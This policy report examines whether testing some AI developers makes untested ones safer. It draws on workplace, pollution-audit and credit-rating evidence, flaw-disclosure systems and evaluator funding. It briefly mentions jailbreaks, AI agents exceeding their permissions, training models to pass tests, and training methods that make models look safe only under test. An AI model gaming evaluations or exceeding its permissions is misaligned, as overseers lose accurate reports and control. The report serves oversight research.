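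Under the vigilant payment, a regulator facing companies that respond to detection does better by investing in detection methods, as long as the payment exceeds the cost of 1. Many of the simulated regulators did invest, and unsafe behaviour became less common. It didn't disappear, because once some companies got used to working safely whatever the regulator did, their regulators could save money by dropping their detection methods, and unsafe companies came back.

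In this model, companies' choices came closest to what was best for society when the detection rate was about 60%. At much higher rates, companies took precautions even where the risk did not justify the delay.

The vigilant payment also depends on someone else discovering what the regulator missed. If the government learns of only half of these failures, a regulator that detects nothing keeps its payment half the time, so the payment has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make good detection worthwhile. If the government never learns of them, every regulator gets the same payment and none has a reason to invest in detection. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring of its own.

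Independent AI evaluators could be paid in a similar way. A funder could finance a fixed number of tests each year, whatever the results, and withdraw the money if a model that the evaluator had cleared turned out to be unsafe. An evaluator whose funding depends on dramatic findings is closer to the regulator paid by bounty. But neither arrangement would give evaluators the power to examine companies that would rather not take part, which Bova and colleagues assume they have.

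### What uninspected workplaces did

The best evidence that inspecting one firm can improve uninspected firms comes from workplace safety in the United States. In 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts conducted 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulate.

In May 2009 OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000. The cut-off was $45,000 in the remaining regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the industry's trade press. OSHA didn't announce the policy, so managers could learn of it only from the coverage.

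Johnson (2020) used the cut-off in *Regulation by Shaming* to study how the publicity affected other workplaces. A site with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with $39,000, but it was more likely to get a press release. Offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a release by only 25 to 30 percentage points (Johnson, 2017, working paper). Johnson then looked at what inspectors found at nearby sites over the following three years. He used inspections OSHA had planned in advance, because those prompted by accidents or complaints might have involved unusually dangerous sites.

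In the working paper, one press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at sites in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a fall of 73%. JLC's *Study* gives the same percentage for the published version. Serious accidents also became less frequent at these sites, so employers had apparently made them safer as well as preparing for inspections. By comparison, earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected site itself by 28% to 48%.

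Johnson's working paper estimated that OSHA would have needed at least 40 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement, and the published paper raised the estimate to 210. The later estimate depends on assumptions about how far the effect spread. Johnson said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that inspectors visit about 311 other sites in the same industry within 31 miles after a press release.

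The sites improved only in areas with strong unions, whether or not their own workers were unionized. If managers had merely become more afraid of an inspection, sites in areas with weak unions should have improved too. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The press releases seem to have worked mainly by raising L, the damage from exposure, and less by raising τ. In a summary, the American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

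Other evidence suggests that inspections deter people who haven't been inspected themselves. Evans and colleagues cite research in which checks on television licences in Austria affected compliance in households that inspectors hadn't visited. They also cite studies of American income tax in which each dollar collected through an audit led people who hadn't been audited to pay many dollars more.

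### Fines on paper mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996. Mills had to report their discharges every month, and managers could go to prison for lying. The mills violated their limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% among all mills under the same regulator, and by about 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mills couldn't be sure how often it punished violations, so they learned from what happened to other mills.

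Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. These had no detectable effect on any mill.

In a later paper, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that many plants already within their limits cut their discharges further after a fine, even one imposed on another plant. One reason may be that discharges vary from month to month, so a plant that expects tougher punishment wants a larger safety margin.

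The mills that had not been fined were still inspected about 1.1 times a year on average, and their monthly reports revealed most violations without a visit. Managers therefore knew that the regulator would probably find out about a violation, and they learned from a neighbour's fine how likely it was to punish them. The study is good evidence that penalising one firm deters others, but it is weaker evidence about firms that nobody is watching, as is the case for many untested AI developers.

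### When violations move elsewhere

Fining one firm can also make a neighbouring firm behave worse. Evans and colleagues examined 489 large plants in the pulp, paper, chemicals, oil-refining and steel industries, mostly in the eastern half of the United States. Regulators fined 86 of them a total of 144 times, with a median fine of $11,500.

After a fine, pollution fell at other plants under the same state regulator, including those in different industries. But it rose at plants in the same industry in other states, up to 600 miles away. A rough calculation by Evans and colleagues suggests that this increase cancelled as much as 70% of the spillover benefit within the state.

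The proposed explanation is that the plants compete for customers. When a regulator puts pressure on one plant, it produces less, and its competitors produce more to fill the gap. Competitors under the same regulator also have more reason to fear a fine, and this outweighs the incentive to expand. Plants across the state border gain customers but have no new reason to fear their own regulator.

In one of their simulations, a regulator increased the pressure on one of ten competing plants, and the other nine didn't expect the regulator to treat them any differently. The first plant cut its pollution, but the others polluted more, which cancelled almost all of the reduction. An earlier study by Gray and Shadbegian (2007) also found that enforcement improved compliance at neighbouring plants in the same state, but not at those across the border. Compliance across the border appeared slightly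 worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

An AI developer that can refuse testing is like the plant across the border. If a competitor delays a product or adds restrictions because of a test, customers can move to the untested developer, so more people use a model that is no safer than before. The effect could be larger in AI than in heavy industry because software has no freight costs and customers can switch to a developer on another continent within minutes.

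### How far the evidence applies to AI

The mills and workplaces could not refuse inspection, so a manager who read about a neighbour's fine had good reason to think he could be fined too. If an AI developer can turn evaluators away, a competitor's bad result is evidence about the competitor, or perhaps about AI models in general, but it doesn't make the developer any more likely to face an unwelcome test.

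The inspectors could also impose fines, whereas an independent evaluator can usually only publish its findings. It is unclear how much weaker this makes the evaluator. The orders that carried no fine did not improve the paper mills, but those orders may not have attracted much public attention. OSHA's press releases did have an effect beyond that of the penalties, since Johnson compared sites with almost the same penalties. Even so, the coverage was about employers fined for breaking the law, and it worked only where workers could pressure their employers, whereas most people at risk from an unsafe AI model don't work for its developer.

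The law also specified what counted as a violation. A mill had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and OSHA's press releases named faults, such as missing guardrails, that other employers could look for in their own plants. AI developers have few comparable limits. A developer worried about being tested may not know what the evaluator will treat as a failure. It could spend a lot on safety and still get a bad result, which makes the spending less worthwhile.

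Finally, there were hundreds of mills and millions of workplaces, but only a small number of companies develop the most capable AI models. A workplace manager has to guess whether OSHA will visit, and news of a nearby inspection can change his guess. A leading AI developer may know from its own contracts and conversations whether an evaluator is coming, so it has less to learn from the testing of other developers. The small number could also be an advantage, because evaluators with enough staff and a right of access could test every leading developer's models, while no agency could inspect 8 million workplaces every year. Each developer would then know that its models would be tested.

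## How findings about one model reach other developers

When evaluators find a weakness in one company's model, other companies can look for it in their own models and fix it. They only have to learn of the weakness and have their own reason to remove it, such as avoiding a scandal. This can happen even if their customers don't read test reports and they don't expect to be tested themselves.

Suppose an untested developer's model has a weakness that would cost the developer $10 million if criminals exploited it, and there is a 10% chance they will. The expected loss is $1 million. Finding the weakness would cost $2 million in red-teaming and fixing it another $500,000, so the developer doesn't look. If an evaluator finds the same weakness in a competitor's model and shares the details, the developer only has to pay for the fix, which costs less than the expected loss. Its model becomes safer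 even if its informed share α and its test probability τ are both zero.

Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors who work with several companies will spread effective protections from one to another. What auditors learn from the most advanced models could also help developers whose models reach the same abilities later.

### Why models share weaknesses

Most developers train their language models on similar text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, so a gap that these methods leave in one model is likely to exist in others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses "universal" flaws, which can affect many general-purpose systems at once. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI tests, compared how safely 39 models behaved in normal use and under attack, and found that all of them did worse under attack. This suggests that vulnerability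 to attack is widespread, although the same attack may not work on every model.

Some models are also derived from others. A company can train an open-weight model further, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, warns that distillation passes on a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Tests of the original model's dangerous capabilities may therefore be a fair indication of what the new model can do, but tests of the original's safeguards would make the new model look safer than it is.

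### From a discovery to another company's fix

A weakness found in one model leads to a fix in another developer's model only if someone reports it, nobody blocks the report's release, the report reaches that developer, the weakness also affects its model, and the developer thinks it worth fixing. Suppose researchers report 70% of the weaknesses they find, half of those reports can be released, half of those reach a given developer, half of those apply to its model, and the developer fixes 60% of the weaknesses that remain. Only about 5 of every 100 weaknesses found would then lead to a fix there. If every releasable report reached the developer, that number would double.

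At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that in his earlier work testing software security, rules set out whom to tell about a flaw and when. But for AI flaws, he simply wrote a paper and posted it online. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that little had improved. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously.

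Researchers may also withhold findings because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. A "safe harbor," created by law or promised by the developer, protects research done in good faith from punishment. Bommasani and colleagues support safe harbors for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to those who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain liable for harm.

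Evaluators who see non-public information usually work under contracts that give the developer considerable influence over what they publish and when. An evaluator could find a weakness in one company's model and be unable to warn another company, even if it was testing both. Some delay is sensible, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it also helps criminals. But a confidentiality clause with no exception for warning other developers can prevent those developers from ever learning of the weakness.

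Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaws. Researchers therefore have to contact every affected company themselves, because any company they don't tell stays exposed.

The main exception is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards)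 and that this had supported their safety work. The Forum has a stake in the programme's success, and neither document gives the number of weaknesses shared or fixed.

The agreement covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum doesn't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out. Most members already have some contact with outside testers, so the arrangement largely misses the developers that would gain most from other people's findings. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

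Competition law is another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that American companies may avoid joint testing and information sharing for fear of an antitrust case, even when the collaboration would clearly be useful. Companies can ask the authorities for guidance, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

In July 2026, nine members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026), developers accused of breaking antitrust law could defend themselves by showing that they had worked together in good faith and only to address an AI security risk covered by the bill. This would remove one reason for developers not to share findings, but the summary doesn't describe any duty to share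 them.

Developers could also test each other's models. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a binding agreement to examine each other's commercial models. Each could then check the other's models for weaknesses it had found in its own. But outsiders already test these two companies' models more than most other developers' models.

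A weakness in one model may not exist in another, or may need a different fix. For example, one developer might use a separate filter to screen requests while another trains the model to refuse them, and an improvement to the filter doesn't help a company that doesn't have one. Even a developer that receives a report about its own model often can't act on it quickly. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms record the model's name but not reliably its version or how the user reached it, and the same model can behave differently in a chatbot and in another company's product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, which shows who needs to act better than a report on one model does.

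Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs is less hopeful about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue" (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Both may be right, because a developer can block a known jailbreak without changing much else, but an agent's tendency to exceed its permissions may show up differently each time.

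Companies also have to decide which weaknesses matter. The Frontier Model Forum has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks the same way across developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, for how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first score is the most important, and it measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do with existing tools, including less protected models. A jailbreak of a careful developer's model could therefore get a lower rating if a careless competitor already offers the same ability to anyone. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

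A developer may not find it worthwhile to fix even a serious weakness. If the weakness in the opening example would cost the developer only $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so it won't spend $500,000 on a fix however clearly someone explains the problem. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How software companies share flaws

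For decades, software security has had a system for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher privately tells a program's maker about a flaw, and the maker gets some time to fix it before it becomes public. If several companies' products contain the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn all of them. The deadline gives companies a reason to act, because a company that ignores the warning will soon have customers using a product with a publicly known flaw.

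There is evidence that this pressure works. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that software makers released fixes sooner when a flaw was public. Another study that year, by Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Telang, found that makers fixed a flaw sooner when more companies shared it, even if those companies sold different kinds of product. One likely reason is that the first company to publish a fix also reveals the flaw in the others' products.

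AI developers may respond less than other software developers. A coordinator can often find which programs contain a faulty piece of code by checking their components, but someone usually has to test an AI model to learn whether it has a flaw, and the result may vary between attempts. There is also no common list of AI products and their weaknesses. Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI at the 2024 workshop, with automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw.

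FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a researcher report a flaw to multiple organisations through one form, with as few as six required answers. The system suggests recipients based on the report's content, and the researcher chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. It puts the report into a standard format that the recipients' software can read. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations on the design, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

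A developer whose model wasn't tested benefits only if the researcher thinks to include it among the report's recipients or if it follows one of the databases. Researchers who have tried an attack on two models may not know that it works on a third. Small companies may also lack the staff to process the reports. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract criminals, but FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster coordination.

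Another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), came in August 2026 from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and other affected organisations would get timely warnings. Krell expects the near misses to be most useful, because an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary rarely become public. SAFE could also use the reports to develop tests that any company can run.

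### Tests that developers can run themselves

A published test can spread a finding further than a report can. Whoever discovers a weakness writes questions or tasks that reveal it, and any developer can then try them on its own model without waiting for an evaluator. MLCommons' jailbreak test, for example, lets developers check their models against attacks that use text or images. Running an existing test costs far less than designing one, so it suits small developers that evaluators don't have time to test.

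Some of the most important tests can't be public. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could teach a model dangerous skills by training it on the questions that test for them. The Forum has developed evaluation data on biological and cyber risks using information shared by its members, and it considers some of its resources too sensitive to publish. An untested developer outside the Forum can therefore find public tests for many common failures, but perhaps not for the rarest and most harmful ones.

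Developers can also train a model to pass a test without making it much safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 30 of 100 published questions. If its developer trains it on the correct responses to those 30, it may get a perfect score and still give dangerous answers to almost 30% of new questions. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, since published questions often end up in the text they collect. Shevlane and colleagues recommend keeping some tests private, which makes cheating harder but prevents untested developers from running those tests themselves.

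A developer that never trains on a test can still be misled by it. If it tries many training methods and keeps the one that scores best, it may choose a method that makes the model look safe only under test conditions. Shevlane and colleagues think this kind of selection has a weaker effect than training on the test directly, but they worry that over many years it could leave the field with methods that produce deceptive models.

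### When shared findings weaken safety work

Free findings can lead a developer to do less testing of its own. Suppose the weakness in the opening example would cost a larger developer $40 million, giving it an expected loss of $4 million. Paying $2.5 million to find and fix the weakness would leave the developer $1.5 million better off. But if there is a 60% chance that a competitor's evaluator will find the weakness and share it in time, waiting is worth 0.6 × ($4 million − $0.5 million), or $2.1 million. The developer therefore waits, and 40% of the time the weakness stays in its model. Sharing still helps developers that would never have looked for the weakness themselves.

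Test results can also reveal how capable a competitor's model is. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a developer might learn from the results that it was falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Pre-release results could also alert the developer to a competitor's coming product and lead it to rush out its own.

The strength of this temptation depends on how close the race is. Suppose releasing first is worth $100 million and skipping a month of safety work adds $15 million to the expected cost of accidents.

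| What the developer believes | Chance of releasing first with full safety work | Chance if it skips a month | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is well ahead | 90% | 95% | $5 million |
| The two are level | 50% | 70% | $20 million |
| It is far behind | 5% | 10% | $5 million |

A developer that thought it was well ahead would do the full safety work. It would skip a month of that work if a test result showed that its competitor had caught up, but not if the result showed that the competitor was far ahead, because skipping the month would then gain it too little.

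Shevlane and colleagues suggested a way for developers to share findings while revealing less. Developers would report unexpected misbehaviour promptly but describe the model's training only broadly, unless the training method itself was the problem. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a high threshold, and withhold the details until its release. The Forum's agreement instead requires members to use shared information only for safety and security. That rule can stop an engineer from copying a technique, but it can't make a manager forget that a competitor is ahead when setting the next release date.

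Shevlane and colleagues raised the catch-up problem as a risk but didn't document a case of it. Safety tests may also reveal little that developers couldn't have guessed. Meserole told Congress that researchers in early 2025 had forecast a score of 87% on a programming test by early 2026, and that the leading models at the start of 2026 all scored around 80%. One forecast on one test is weak evidence, but companies also advertise their models' abilities at launch. The danger is therefore probably greatest when developers share capability results from unreleased models. It is probably much smaller when they share a weakness in a safeguard, because competitors learn what to fix but little about how far behind they are.

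## Who pays evaluators and whether their results are believed

Evaluators' published results influence customers who check safety, buyers who distrust models without such results, and developers who fear being tested next. If evaluators pass unsafe models, or if buyers think they do, a developer gains less from making a safe one.

Suppose half of all models are safe. A safe model is worth 10 to each buyer, an unsafe one is worth nothing, and every buyer reads the test results. The evaluator passes every safe model and some unsafe ones. Buyers know how often unsafe models pass, so they pay what a passed model is worth on average.

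| Unsafe models that pass | Price of a passed model | Average revenue from an unsafe model | Extra revenue from a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 25% | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 75% | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.43 |

If a safe model costs 2 more per customer to provide, developers still earn more by making safe models when the evaluator passes half of unsafe ones, but not when it passes three quarters. Unsafe developers then often get the same price as safe ones, and that price is low because buyers know a model that passed may be unsafe. An honest evaluator with a bad reputation does some of the same harm, because it also lowers the price safe developers get. If it never passes an unsafe model but buyers believe it passes 75% of them, a safe developer gets 5.71 instead of 10.

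Random mistakes also weaken the incentive, as we saw with the accuracy threshold q, but an evaluator's mistakes may favor the developer. An evaluator hired by a developer usually wants to be hired again. An unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure, because it may lose early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

A developer that controls which test results are published can mislead buyers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose it commissions five tests of an unsafe model, each with an 80% chance of catching the problem. If the tests' errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one test misses the problem, in which case the developer can publish only that result.

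### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment biases inspectors, and that changing how they are paid helps, comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water.

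The system's rules let the state's pollution board withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010. Another 240 plants stayed under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

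- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

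Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

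The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while back-checks found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

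Honest reporting may also have spread a little to plants under the old system, where audit firms became more accurate if they had recently been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence and suggest that the auditors had realised someone might check their work there too.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the reduction in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants influence the average, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the overall effect to 0.11.

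Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to serious punishment. An honest report on an AI model may similarly achieve little if neither customers nor a regulator will act on it.

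Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and make up the readings. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

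The board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

A second evaluator could repeat some of the first one's tests on the same version of an AI model. This would work well for a fixed set of questions but less well for red-teaming, where two honest teams may find different weaknesses. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, they might have a reason not to report an unusual flaw.

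### The same conflict in credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

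They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business side, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the payment method at random.

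A few large agencies dominate credit rating, so each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this should encourage honesty, but conclude from recent American history that reputation isn't enough without oversight. Reform has also been limited. A 2002 law put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body but let companies go on choosing and paying them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but they did not succeed.

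### AI evaluators in late 2026

Some AI evaluators avoid taking money from developers. METR, which relies mainly on donations, refused payment for its assessment of the July attack on Hugging Face. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation, because the evidence was in the company's internal records. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine those records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

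Donors can have interests too. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote independent audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insuring AI, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Both could gain if the institute's ideas are adopted. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not from executives.

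In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, the conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. A developer that dislikes these conditions can still look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted them.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its staff will tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

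Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

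OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It did not say publicly what else they had done.

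Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who is right. Confidentiality rules are legitimate, and a company may have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

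Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR. The agreement with METR that OpenAI announced in November suggests it didn't. It is harder for outsiders to tell how freely OpenAI's employees will talk to METR.

### A simulated market for AI tests

No one has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators. Dave and colleagues instead built a computer simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, developers divide their budgets between general research, safety and product work. Customers choose partly by published test scores, but how satisfied they are depends on what the models can really do.

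In one version, every participant follows fixed rules. In the other, language models play the developers, funders and regulator. Each run lasts 40 months.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens when the evaluator keeps its tests private, so developers can't tailor their models to them. They measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of customers whose needs best match the test. When all 13 tests in the simulation went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and grew on three in the runs with language models. In the rule-based runs, it shrank on nine and grew on four.

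Private tests can widen the gap between a model's score and its usefulness because they may not measure quite the same skills as the public ones. Suppose a public medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. A model with a true ability of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning scores 0.605. If the private version weights both skills equally, the same model scores 0.65, though it is no more useful to doctors. If the public score already overstated the model's usefulness, the private score overstates it more.

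Something similar happened on the simulated clinical test, because developers had put more work into reasoning than into medical knowledge. When the private tests gave each skill the same weight as the public ones did, the gap did not consistently increase on any test. An evaluator that switches to secret questions therefore also needs to check that they measure the same skills as the old ones.

Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that earns money from the developers it scores. Developers could pay to enter several versions of a model and have the best score count, and could buy early information about new tests. In a real case of multiple entries, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Taking the best score from ten equally good versions raises the expected score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the random variation between them.

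The effect of this on market concentration differed between the two versions of the simulation. In 30 rule-based runs, the market became slightly more concentrated among a few developers, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In two runs with language models, it became less concentrated. In both of those runs, one developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its budget by about 2 points, and the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly. Two runs are far too few to establish any of these language-model results.

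Dave and colleagues warn that the simulation generates hypotheses and doesn't predict any real market. They chose many of its settings themselves, including the skills each test measures, and they had no real market to check the results against. The evaluator also scores all six developers, so the simulation can't show what happens to an untested developer.

### Competing designs for paying evaluators

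Buyers could pay for tests, as investors pay some rating agencies, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Most proposals therefore give the job to a fund, a licensed company or an insurer.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no developer would have a commercial relationship with its own assessor. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and philanthropists could contribute. The fund resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but there the board could also punish plants. An AI fund without a right of access could pay for a test but couldn't make a developer accept it. If contributions were voluntary, developers could also threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

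Public money would remove that threat, and it already funds the UK AI Security Institute. But governments can have reasons to want a good or bad result, for instance to promote a national AI industry. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free of political as well as commercial influence. A law that fixed the institute's budget for several years and required it to publish its results would help, though it would also make a poorly performing institute harder to reform.

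Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers pay for the checks. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition keeps their standards up to date. Some legislators have taken up versions of the idea.

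The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically both choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers could then compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A government can threaten to withdraw licences, but Gujarat's board had a similar power, and most of its auditors' readings near the limit were still unreliable. Assigning verifiers at random would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but also some of the competition that supporters value.

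Fathom, which turned a related proposal by Dean Ball into model legislation, would make verification compulsory only for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For harm to individuals and property, it prefers a voluntary system that offers developers legal clarity and access to insurance. Fathom accepts in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits the voluntary system better than the compulsory one, and leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

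The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay the resulting claims from its own capital. Similarly, a regulator in the model by Bova and colleagues loses its vigilant payment if it misses an unsafe company. Insurers also benefit if their customers become safer after buying a policy. The institute notes that car insurers have invested in safety training and headlight design for this reason.

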